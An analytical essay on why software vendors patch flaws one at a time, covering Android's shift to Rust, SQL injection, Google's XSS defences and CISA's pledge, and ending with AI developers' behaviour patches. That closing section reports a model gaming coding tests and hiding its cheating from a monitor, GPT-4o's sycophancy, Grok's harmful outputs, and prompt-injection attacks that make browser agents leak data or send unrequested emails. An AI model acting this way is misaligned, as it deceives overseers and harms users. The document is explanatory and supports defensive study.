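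Google ruled out rewriting Android's old code because it considered replacing tens of millions of lines "simply not feasible", even with every Android engineer working on it. It also saw less need for a rewrite because about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old.

Farhang and colleagues' figures make Android's flaws look much older. They measured an average of about 1,350 days, or 3.7 years, from the first line of code involved in a flaw to the bulletin announcing its repair. They describe this as a maximum, since the line may have been harmless until somebody changed the code around it. Their data also include Qualcomm and kernel flaws, and a few very old flaws can raise the average even if half the flaws are young. Still, Google's case for leaving old code alone depends on flaws being young, and Google made that measurement itself.

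### What happened to the number of flaws

In December 2022, Google reported that most of the new code in Android 13 was in memory-safe languages (Google, 2022). It had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, in which nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability. The table combines figures from that report with later ones. The last column is an estimate that assumes the counts and percentages cover the same flaws.

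| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of Android's flaws | Other flaws (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | about 36 | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | no count given | under 20% | – |

The 2024 count is a projection based on the 27 flaws counted by September. Vander Stoep published the 2025 share in November 2025 and expected it to change little.

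The share of memory flaws fell mainly because their number fell by about 84%. Other flaws roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, but this accounts for little of the fall in share. If memory flaws had stayed at 223 and only the others had risen to 115, the share in 2024 would have been 66% instead of 24%.

The remaining memory flaws were still the most dangerous, making up 36% of all flaws in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Google explains that a flaw in the permission rules usually gives access to one kind of information, while a memory error can give an attacker everything the process can reach. Counting total flaws therefore probably understates how much users gained from the change.

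### How much of the fall came from the new languages

The yearly count fell faster than a change of language would explain. If programmers had stopped writing C and C++ altogether in 2019, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed in its simulation, about 13.5% of the old flaws would have remained after five years. The count would have dropped from 223 to about 30, or only to about 66 with the 4.1-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in open-source projects.

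Google put the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android at about 36 for 2024, although its programmers were still writing C and C++. In Android 13, about 79% of the new code in the system's lower layers was in those two languages. After subtracting deleted lines, Google's own programmers added about as much C++ as Rust in 2024, and Rust moved only slightly ahead in 2025.

Something else must therefore have helped, unless flaws in Android disappear much faster than Google assumed. Google introduced several tools in the same years, including Scudo, a memory allocator (the part of the system that hands out blocks of memory) that makes many errors harder to exploit. Google also extended its fuzzing of old code, which would have removed old flaws sooner. Google accepts that such work may explain why the results were better than its simulation predicted.

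Google still thinks the languages were a major factor. It argues that other projects used the same tools without a similar change in their mix of flaws, but it doesn't name them or give their figures. The share of memory flaws also closely followed the share of new code in unsafe languages, as one would expect if the languages mattered. But both were moving steadily in one direction, as were many other things at Google.

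A change in where people look for bugs could also have contributed to the fall in reported memory errors. If bounty hunters turned from C++ to Java, for instance, they would have reported fewer memory errors and more mistakes in the permission rules, even if the C++ had not improved. The rise in other flaws up to 2022 fits this explanation. But memory errors are the most valuable flaws to attackers and usually to bounty hunters, so a large shift away from them would be surprising if they were still easy to find.

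### Rust compared with C++

Comparing the languages directly avoids some of these problems. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the image-decoding library CrabbyAVIF. Google caught the flaw before release, and Scudo would have made it unexploitable on phones that use it.

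Finding one flaw in that much code is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to 1.1 per million lines. If the Rust code is two years old on average and flaws last 2.5 years, only about 55% of its flaws have been found, which raises the upper limit to about 2 per million.

The figure for C and C++ is at least as doubtful. In 2022 Google reported more than one flaw per thousand lines in "many" of its C and C++ components, with media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for payments) as examples. These components handle data from strangers, so they probably have the most flaws and get the most attention. At 1,000 flaws per million lines, 20 million lines of C and C++ would have contained 20,000 flaws. Ten years as bad as 2019 would have put only 2,230 in the bulletins, about 110 per million lines. The true density is higher because the bulletins leave out minor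 flaws and those that Google catches before release, but 1,000 per million may describe only the worst components.

Even by the least favourable of these numbers, 2 against 110, Rust has about one fiftieth as many memory flaws. The claim of a thousandfold reduction is shaky, but the advantage is hard to explain away.

Vander Stoep also found that Google's engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so the differences are unlikely to mean simply that the Rust programmers were better.

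Google uses Rust for new code, so Rust changes probably go into new components more often, while many C++ changes alter old ones. Changing old code is more likely to break something, whatever the language. A fairer comparison of the two languages would look only at new components, and Google hasn't published one.

### What the explanations predict

Google began moving Android to memory-safe languages before the EU's new liability rules of 2024, and American law stayed much as it was, so liability law did not cause the change. If Google had waited until the law made it pay for its users' losses, it would still be patching bugs one at a time.

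Google did pay for the patches, though. In the earlier example, a vendor that bears 1% of its users' losses keeps patching when a patch costs $100,000. Above about $230,000 a patch, the class-level fix becomes cheaper for that vendor, even with no change in the law. With 223 flaws a year instead of 40, still at $100,000 a patch, patching would cost it about $149 million over ten years, almost three times the invented $50 million for the fix. The real cost of bringing Rust to Android is unknown and may be much higher, but Google's own explanation, that managing memory errors was costing more and more, fits this reasoning.

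The old-code view predicts that a vendor will wait for a usable language and then leave most of its old code alone, which is what Google did. Rust's first stable release came only two months before the Stagefright disclosure, and the language was still new when Google hardened the media code. By 2019 it had been in use for four more years. Under this view, old code was also the reason vendors had to keep patching, but Android's memory flaws fell sharply while most of its code was still unsafe.

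After more than three years of monthly patches, Android still had 223 memory flaws in 2019 because programmers kept adding new ones. Once they added fewer, patching helped clear the flaws from old code.

The publicity after Stagefright quickly led to more patching, and then to hardening the next year. Google decided to adopt memory-safe languages about three years after that, without mentioning a comparable scandal. This fits the view that outside pressure rewards visible repairs. But the numbered flaws in the bulletins also gave Google part of its evidence that it should prevent memory errors.

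The race to market had less influence on Android, because Android already had the largest share of the phone market and Google did not need to delay a release to rewrite anything. If Rust does shorten reviews and prevent withdrawn changes, then after the initial training it lowers K, the cost of the class-level fix, whereas a race would normally raise it.

### The code Google does not control

Google decides which languages Android's programmers use, but not which ones chip makers use. Vander Stoep's figures cover Google's own code and open-source code, so the share of under 20% is weak evidence about the chip makers' private code.

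Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists about 50 flaws from hardware companies, including 20 from the chip maker MediaTek and 14 from Qualcomm. Attackers may already have been using one of them, in Qualcomm's display software. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* traces it to an integer overflow, the same kind of mistake as in Stagefright, and reports that it affects more than 200 types of chip. Google's security team told Qualcomm about it in December 2025, and Qualcomm told its customers in February. Adam Boynton, of the security firm Jamf, says phone makers and carriers still control when such a patch reaches people, which can take days to months in companies.

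Google has shortened that wait for parts of its own code. The March bulletin also contained a critical flaw in Android's media software that, much like Stagefright, could let an attacker run code remotely without user action. Google could send the fix to eligible phones through its Play service, without waiting for makers or carriers. Since Android 10, it has been able to update a growing list of components this way. New flaws are still reported every month, and *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes another critical one in Android's System component.

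Google has also begun adding memory-safe code to the modem, the part of a phone that connects to the mobile network and runs essentially its own operating system. Researchers at Google's Project Zero had taken over Pixel modems through the internet and listed more than two dozen flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, 18 of them severe. Jacobs writes in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that patching those flaws left the modem's code as complicated and exposed as before. For the Pixel 10, Google used an existing open-source Rust library to replace only the code that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address system. The Rust code adds about 371 kilobytes to the modem's software, which still contains tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++.

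## Where the explanations disagree and what other cases show

Android's memory flaws fell without any change in American liability law, but Android is one product of a very rich company, and several explanations fit it. The explanations differ more clearly in other cases. People who blame the law expect vendors to remove classes of flaw only when they bear more of their users' losses. People who blame old code expect vendors to act once a cheap and usable fix exists. Google's experience raises the question of whether one owner has to control all the code. CISA hoped that public promises would lead vendors to act.

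### Microsoft and its customers

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread by themselves from computer to computer through flaws in Microsoft's software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for a different web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The company then stopped work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers took security training and reviewed code. Gates later put the cost at more than $100 million. In 2004 Microsoft made the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. Its steps include analysing likely attacks, avoiding risky functions and testing before release.

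The law had not changed, but customers had threatened to leave. Lost customers count towards the vendor's share of the loss, so market pressure had probably increased that share. The episode also limits the lemons argument, because buyers can notice a worm even when they cannot detect the flaw it exploits.

These efforts did not eliminate memory errors, which still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigned CVE numbers in 2019. According to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), the problem was getting worse as the company's code grew. Two days later, Microsoft (2019) added that the share had hardly changed for more than a decade, and that tools and guidance were "demonstrably not preventing" such flaws.

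The constant share suggests that training and testing worked no better on memory errors than on other mistakes. The programme could still have reduced both. If it had cut total flaws from 1,000 to 500 and memory errors from 700 to 350, the share would have stayed at 70%. Microsoft released its own memory-safe language, C#, in 2002, but it has a garbage collector, as Java does. So for most of this period the company had the money and the motive but no practical replacement for C++ in the core of Windows. By 2019 Microsoft was recommending Rust.

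The next crisis had a different cause. In May and June 2023 the Chinese group Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, according to GeekWire. TechTarget (2024) explains that the group forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage.

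Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, as concluding that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". In May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. Later that year it moved its signing keys into hardware that replaces them automatically and is designed to prevent copying. Replacing the stolen key alone would have been like patching a single bug, while the new arrangement makes the mistake much harder to repeat.

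Microsoft acted both times after public embarrassment, though no court had made it pay for its users' losses. This is some evidence that a vendor's share of the losses has to rise before it acts, but not that the law has to be what raises it. Public pressure doesn't necessarily last. For example, the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

### Why SQL injection survives

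SQL injection is the strongest evidence that an easy fix is not enough to eliminate a type of flaw. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send files, to steal data from more than 2,700 organisations by later counts. The vendor, Progress Software, released a patch within days, but had to patch more SQL injection flaws in the same product in June and July.

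Using placeholders takes almost no effort for one query, but a product may have thousands of queries. If programmers use placeholders correctly 99.9% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a product with 1,000 queries has only a 37% chance of containing no flaw. Better training might raise the rate of correct use to 99.95%, and the chance of no flaw to about 61%. A rule that the compiler enforces can bring that chance close to 100%, but the vendor first has to find and rewrite every old query that breaks the rule.

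Placeholders can stand for a value, such as a name or a price, but not for the name of a column. A programmer who lets visitors sort a list by price or by date may therefore go back to pasting text into the command. A safe library has to offer another way to choose the column, such as a fixed list of names.

The tools also make the mistake easy. PHP, the language behind much of the web, gained placeholders for the MySQL database in 2004, and in 2015 it dropped an older set of database functions that lacked them. But the functions that replaced them still accept a glued query. The maintainers of a language or database library could end much of the problem by removing that option. Doing so would break many working programs, and the maintainers would get the complaints while the users of other people's products got the benefit. Anderson's rule therefore applies to the maintainers as it does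 to vendors, and making vendors such as Progress liable would affect the maintainers only indirectly.

Lord and colleagues distinguish between classes of flaw that a company can eliminate alone and those that need a coordinated industry effort. They say nobody can sort the classes properly without knowing how widespread each one is. SQL injection seems to belong in both groups. A company that controls its own code can ban glued queries. Google did this for its Spanner database, whose internal interface rejects ordinary text much as the `run` function does, and it says SQL injection is now practically absent from its own code. But thousands of small vendors have no team to write such an interface and depend on whatever their tools allow.

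### Google's web applications

Google had more trouble with cross-site scripting. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) gives the example of a photo-sharing site where one user invites another to view an album, and the site builds a notice that includes the album's title. An attacker can give an album a title containing HTML, the code that browsers turn into pages, and hide a program in that HTML. The victim's browser then runs the program with the victim's access to the site.

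A programmer can repair that notice by converting the title's special characters so that the browser displays them as text. But the right conversion depends on whether the text will appear in a link, a style setting or a paragraph, and a large application can have hundreds or thousands of places where untrusted text reaches a page. Kern had himself recommended training and review, and found that they reduced the number of flaws but didn't give him much confidence that none were left.

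Google gave text that is safe to display a separate type, `SafeHtml`. Only a few reviewed functions can produce it. Some remove anything dangerous from untrusted text, and others accept only text that a programmer wrote in the source code. The functions that write to the page accept `SafeHtml` but not ordinary text, so reviewers can concentrate on the few functions that produce it.

One of Google's largest applications moved to a strict version of this system in early 2013. Its developers recorded 31 cross-site scripting bugs in 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014. A second large application, only partly converted, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these figures anecdotal because nobody knows how many bugs would have appeared without the change.

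*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google applied the idea to all its JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages. From early 2018 the compiler rejected new code that used the dangerous functions. Google exempted existing files so that nobody had to stop work, then gradually cleaned them up. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million files were still exempt. In one product, cross-site scripting flaws that arise inside the browser fell from ten in the year before the change to two during it and one in the year after.

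Those counts are small, and the team was among the keenest. Across the company, such flaws made up a shrinking share of serious outside reports, but other defences may have contributed to the decline. The location of the remaining flaws is better evidence. A growing proportion came from old code that did not use the new functions, even though the amount of such code was falling. This is what one would expect if the new code was safer.

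The change cost less than it might seem. Programmers submitted roughly 10,000 changes involving JavaScript a week, and the security team averaged fewer than eight exemption requests a week over five months. Converting the product with ten flaws took a few tens of programmers about a year, alongside other work. Suppose there were 30, each costing $300,000 a year. By the earlier cost comparison, avoiding nine flaws a year at $100,000 a patch saves Google about $4 million over ten years, not counting its users' losses. The conversion pays for itself if it took less than about 45% of the team's time that year. The shared library costs extra, but Google could spread that cost over hundreds of products.

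Cross-site scripting accounted for 35.6% of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018, according to Weichselbaum's *Modern security features for web apps*. By showing managers in dollars which mistake kept recurring, these payments may have discouraged patching bugs one at a time. Critics of bounties say they make that approach cheaper.

### Whether one owner has to control the code

Google keeps most of its code in one repository, and its programmers use the same build tools. Wang and colleagues say this makes their method easier to apply, as do compulsory code review and a rule that designated people must approve changes to certain files. A small security team can then block a dangerous function everywhere at once. A company with 50 separate repositories might have to negotiate the same change 50 times.

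Any single project can adopt the checks, and Google has published most of its tools. Google has also tried to have browsers enforce the rule, which doesn't require a single owner. A feature called Trusted Types lets a website tell the browser to refuse ordinary text in places where it could run as code. PortSwigger reported that Google had switched it on for several of its own applications and that security engineers had since found no flaws of this kind in them. It also reported that browsers based on Chromium already supported the feature.

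But each website still has to turn the feature on and repair whatever breaks. Google nearly eliminated cross-site scripting in the code it controls and gave away many of the tools, but in August 2025 it described these flaws as still the dominant class of bugs exploited on the web (Google, 2025). Free tools lower K for other vendors, but they don't rewrite old pages or give anyone the authority to refuse a colleague's code. Control seems to matter a great deal, but only over a product's own code, not the whole industry's.

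### CISA's pledge

In May 2024 CISA asked software companies to sign a voluntary pledge. Axios' *Big Tech companies sign CISA pledge to improve security practices* (2024) reports that Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, said the country couldn't "play whack-a-mole" with 18,000 new vulnerabilities a year, one at a time. Each company that signed promised a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year. One goal was to reduce at least one class of vulnerability of its choice. The others included wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), fewer default passwords and better vulnerability records.

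CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* states that the agency neither enforces nor verifies the promises. According to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program*, Easterly defended this approach by arguing that customers would see which companies had acted. The pledge was therefore partly an attempt to solve the lemons problem by giving buyers information.

By the halfway mark of CISA's secure-by-design pledge, 248 companies had signed, up from 68 at the start, and about 15 had published concrete reports of progress. Jack Cable, who helped run the pledge, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that this exceeded expectations. CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because customers would see their silence. He also said there was no single source of data on whether a company was reducing a class of flaws.

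CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page listed only ten companies in mid-2025, or at most 4% of the signatories. When so few companies report, a buyer learns almost nothing from any one company's absence from the list. Of the 15 titled reports the page linked to, eight were about logins and passwords, and one, from the internet company Cloudflare, was specifically about reducing classes of vulnerability. The list was incomplete, since it left out Google, whose work Cable had praised, and some of the general reports may cover classes of flaw too. Even so, companies seem to have reported mostly on changes that customers can see and that don't require rewriting code.

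The pledge was still open to new signatories in January 2026. By then Cable had left CISA and founded a company. Beard (2025) reports in *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step* that Cable wanted customers to press vendors harder. In its August 2026 review, CISA asked vendors to publish plans for the classes of flaw they had not yet eliminated, but Help Net Security observed that the agency did not explain why the voluntary pledges had underdelivered.

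There is no good measure of what the pledge changed. Google's work on cross-site scripting began years before the pledge, so a signatory's progress may not be a result of signing. The pledge may have sped up some work on logins, but there is very little evidence that it led companies to fix classes of flaws they would otherwise have left alone.

### How the explanations compare

The table compares each explanation with the cases so far. The second column gives each explanation's term in the vendor's cost comparison, where K is the cost of the class-level fix, r is the number of flaws a year, p is the cost of a patch, L is the users' loss per flaw, and s is the vendor's share of that loss.

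| Explanation | Term | What it predicts | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors did not pay for the harm | s | Vendors remove classes of flaw after their share of the loss rises | Microsoft's 2002 programme, after customers threatened to leave | Google's cross-site scripting work, which pays even at s = 0 |
| Buyers rewarded speed | K | Vendors act once a delay no longer costs them the market | Windows, made secure only after it had won | SQL injection, since placeholders hardly delay a release |
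| Buyers could not see security | s | Vendors improve what buyers can check | The pledge reports, mostly about logins | Google's web applications, whose users could not see the change |
| Prevention earns no credit | r, as managers see it | Vendors act where somebody counts the class of flaw | Google, which counted bugs before and after | Microsoft, which had the records from 2004 and still had the same share in 2019 |
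| Disclosure rewarded single fixes | p | Vendors patch narrowly and repeatedly | The 2022 attacks, half of them on variants of patched flaws | Google, which paid large bounties and still removed the class |
| Old code was too costly to replace | K | Vendors act once a usable fix exists, first in new code | Android after Rust matured | SQL injection in new code |
| Patching singly was sensible | L and r | Vendors act only where flaws are numerous or often attacked | The small share of flaws that attackers use | MOVEit, where one flaw exposed thousands of organisations |

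No explanation fits every case. For memory errors, old code and the late arrival of Rust explain the most. For SQL injection, the cost of the fix matters much less than who has the authority to impose it, a factor the original list of explanations barely mentions. Liability and customer pressure help determine whether anyone with that authority uses it.

### What would settle the matter

The best test so far of the externality argument will come soon, when the EU's new liability rules and then the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply. If the argument is right, vendors that sell in the EU should adopt class-level fixes faster than similar vendors that don't.

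To measure the effect of European rules, researchers should compare products sold in Europe with products that have no European sales, matched by size, age, language and type of customer. Comparing European and American products could hide the effect, because many vendors sell the same program everywhere. If a European rule made a vendor ban glued queries, its American customers would get the safer version too. Researchers should also compare the change in each group. If the share of products that reject glued queries rises from 40% to 60% in the European group and from 35% to 47% in the other, the rules may account for eight percentage points of the European increase.

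The study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of the outside products and 20% of the European ones adopted a class-level fix within three years, researchers would need about 200 products in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need several kinds of data about each one:

- The type of mistake and the exact product in every CVE record, which many records still lack.
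- Direct measures of practice, such as the share of new code in memory-safe languages and the number of remaining calls to functions that accept glued queries.
- The size and age of the code and how hard people searched it, because AI tools can now produce hundreds of reports in a month.
- The dates when each product went on sale in Europe, and when its vendor began preparing for the rules.

The direct measures matter most. CISA warned the pledge's signatories that work on a class of flaw can raise the number of CVE entries at first, as the vendor finds and reports old mistakes. Counting only CVE entries could therefore make successful work look like failure.

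If European vendors eliminated SQL injection sooner but did nothing different about memory errors, that would suggest liability works where K is small. If both groups began rewriting C code as AI translation became cheaper, that would support the old-code view. If the European vendors only patched faster, the rules would have sped up repairs without changing how vendors write software.

Researchers would have to start soon, because vendors are already preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act and a baseline from 2028 would be too late. Much of the information will exist, since the Act requires manufacturers to document their security design. But manufacturers only have to show those files to regulators, so the study would depend on regulators or vendors agreeing to share them.

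## The case that AI developers face the same incentives

Companies that build AI systems also release products with known kinds of failure and repair them afterwards. Some critics think they do this because, as with software vendors, the harm falls mostly on other people, a quick repair ends the bad publicity, and nobody gets credit for preventing a failure. These critics expect AI developers to keep fixing the failures that reach the news without addressing their causes.

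Their quickest repairs are behaviour patches, which are changes to an AI product aimed at one observed failure.

### Three ways to patch a chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and the customer posts the conversation online. The developer has three common ways to respond:

- It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. Someone adds "Never promise a refund", and the change applies from the next conversation.
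- It can add a filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. A filter that blocks the word "refund" takes an afternoon to build, though it also stops the chatbot from explaining the shop's real refund policy.
- It can train the model further. Developers first put a model through pretraining, a long training on a very large body of data, and then through post-training, a shorter one that shapes its behaviour. Adding a few hundred conversations in which the chatbot declines to promise refunds may take days, while a new pretraining run can take months.

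After any of these changes, a customer who asks the chatbot to draft a letter confirming the refund may still get one. The model still tends to give people what they ask for, just as the login form still inserted text into commands after the programmer patched the name field.

Behaviour patches usually cost less than software patches, but their speed matters more. In the earlier cost comparison, a vendor that paid $100,000 per patch had to bear 3.6% of its users' losses before the class-level fix became cheaper. If a patch costs $10,000, that share rises to 5.4%, and even free patches would raise it only to 5.6%. AI developers mostly run their models on their own servers, so nobody has to install a patch before it takes effect. If faster repair also halves the users' loss per failure, the share at $10,000 a patch rises to about 11%.

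### The argument from visible failures

Suppose a model fails in 100 different ways, and users notice and complain about 30 of them. The other 70 include confident but wrong medical answers that users believe. A developer who patches 27 of the 30 reduces complaints by 90% but the number of ways to fail by only 27%. An outsider who sees only the complaints might conclude that the developer had found and removed a common cause.

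Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more general version of this argument in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He argued that machine learning is better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, so it would widen gaps such as the one between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. He also worried about systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. Punishing the bad behaviour that people catch would leave the rest in place. He was writing about a future economy full of advanced AI, so applying his argument to chatbot repairs extends it.

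Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, had described a related problem on the website Arbital. An AI system told to make people happy might plan to give them heroin. If its programmers forbid that, its next best plan may be to give them another drug that the ban doesn't cover. He called this the "nearest unblocked strategy".

OpenAI produced some experimental evidence in March 2025. A model it was training on programming tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The experiment covered one kind of misbehaviour in one training set-up, but the result is what the argument predicts.

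### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

In post-training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

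OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The testers' doubts lost out because no figure supported them, which is much the same reason that prevention work loses out.

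OpenAI repaired the model quickly. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to its training methods.

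These promises go well beyond a behaviour patch, which counts against the critics. But a test before release is closer to fuzzing than to a class-level fix, because it catches the failure without removing the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers. Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that human judges, and models trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and any developer that trains on approval still has that problem.

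In August 2025 OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-5, had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. Many users then complained that GPT-5 felt cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it also made GPT-5 warmer, though it said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A developer whose customers miss the old behaviour has a reason not to remove its cause completely, a pressure that vendors of insecure databases never faced.

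### Grok's prompts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network X, so its failures are easy to see. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several from 2025.

In February, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this lasted a few hours.

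xAI blamed the May incident on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and this time it did more than reverse the change. Its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watching Grok's answers round the clock. These measures dealt with the whole category of unreviewed changes.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traces this to an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI had added over the weekend and removed that Tuesday. xAI later said, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a code update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. xAI deleted them and said it had "refactored the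 entire system".

Within days, xAI announced two new faults in its next model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler joke, and when asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" to fix this (quoted in Willison 2025). Willison, a programmer, noticed on his blog that some of the wording xAI blamed for the Hitler posts was missing from the prompt history the company had published since May. He suggested publishing new prompts automatically, because doing it by hand was clearly not working.

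Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist whom Czopek interviewed, said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. This is why a prompt patch works so quickly, and why a careless sentence can cause the next scandal. Not all of these failures had the same cause, however. In the February and May incidents, somebody had told Grok to do roughly what it did, so removing the instruction removed the cause.

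### Grok's images

Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. Grok's account produced millions of such images in December and January, according to *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* in The Indian Express.

The company responded in stages. On 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of complaints, X's safety team blamed users and threatened to suspend those who made illegal images, but Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found no change to Grok itself. By 9 January, X users needed a paid subscription to make images, though Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made them for free. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing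 clothing, even for subscribers, according to DW. AP's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) added that xAI would also block such images where they were illegal.

Grok kept making sexualised images in less public places after X announced new limits. Nine Reuters reporters tested the limits soon afterwards. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that the chatbot still made sexualised images of people even after the reporters said that the subjects had not consented, although Grok's public account produced fewer. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed WIRED's discovery of dozens of sexual fakes of real people on Grok's own website, and noted that guides to evading the limits were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok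 створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had by then provisionally found that xAI had not built in proper safeguards from the outset and that there was no evidence yet that the new ones worked.

Quartz applied the visible-failures argument to the paywall, reasoning that when fewer people have access, there are fewer public disasters and headlines, and outsiders find it harder to check whether the problem has gone. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November 2026, allege that the paywall also turned the feature into a source of revenue, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had predicted in *Sexualized images on X* that the company would adjust Grok to stop the scandal from growing, as it had the time before, and leave the real issue alone.

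### Browser agents and hidden instructions

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks on things for its user. A page can contain text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background, that tells the agent to send the user's emails to a stranger. The agent's model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and it may follow the hidden instructions. Security specialists call this prompt injection, after SQL injection.

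In July 2025 the browser company Brave told its competitor Perplexity that a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser hand over the user's email address and a login code. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. By 13 August the vulnerability seemed to be fixed, but after publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that this kind of attack still partly worked. In October it showed that Comet would also follow instructions written in nearly invisible text inside an image.

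OpenAI tries to find such attacks before real attackers do. In December 2025 it described an AI attacker it had trained to break into the agent in its Atlas browser. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and released the improved version, but said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely to ever be fully solved. Anthropic had reported in November that a determined simulated attacker succeeded against its new browser agent about 1% of the time. At that rate, a malicious page that 10,000 agents visited would take over about 100 of them.

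Filters have a poor record against attackers who adapt. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety rules) and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers on most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

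Other researchers have tried to block the whole class by design. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the user's command from untrusted text, much as placeholders do for SQL. If a user asks it to send Bob the document he requested in the meeting notes, one model sees only that request and writes a short program. A second model, which cannot send anything, reads the notes and finds Bob's address and the document's name. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before sending anything. An instruction hidden in the notes can make the second model return a false address, which the rules may catch, but it cannot add a step to the program.

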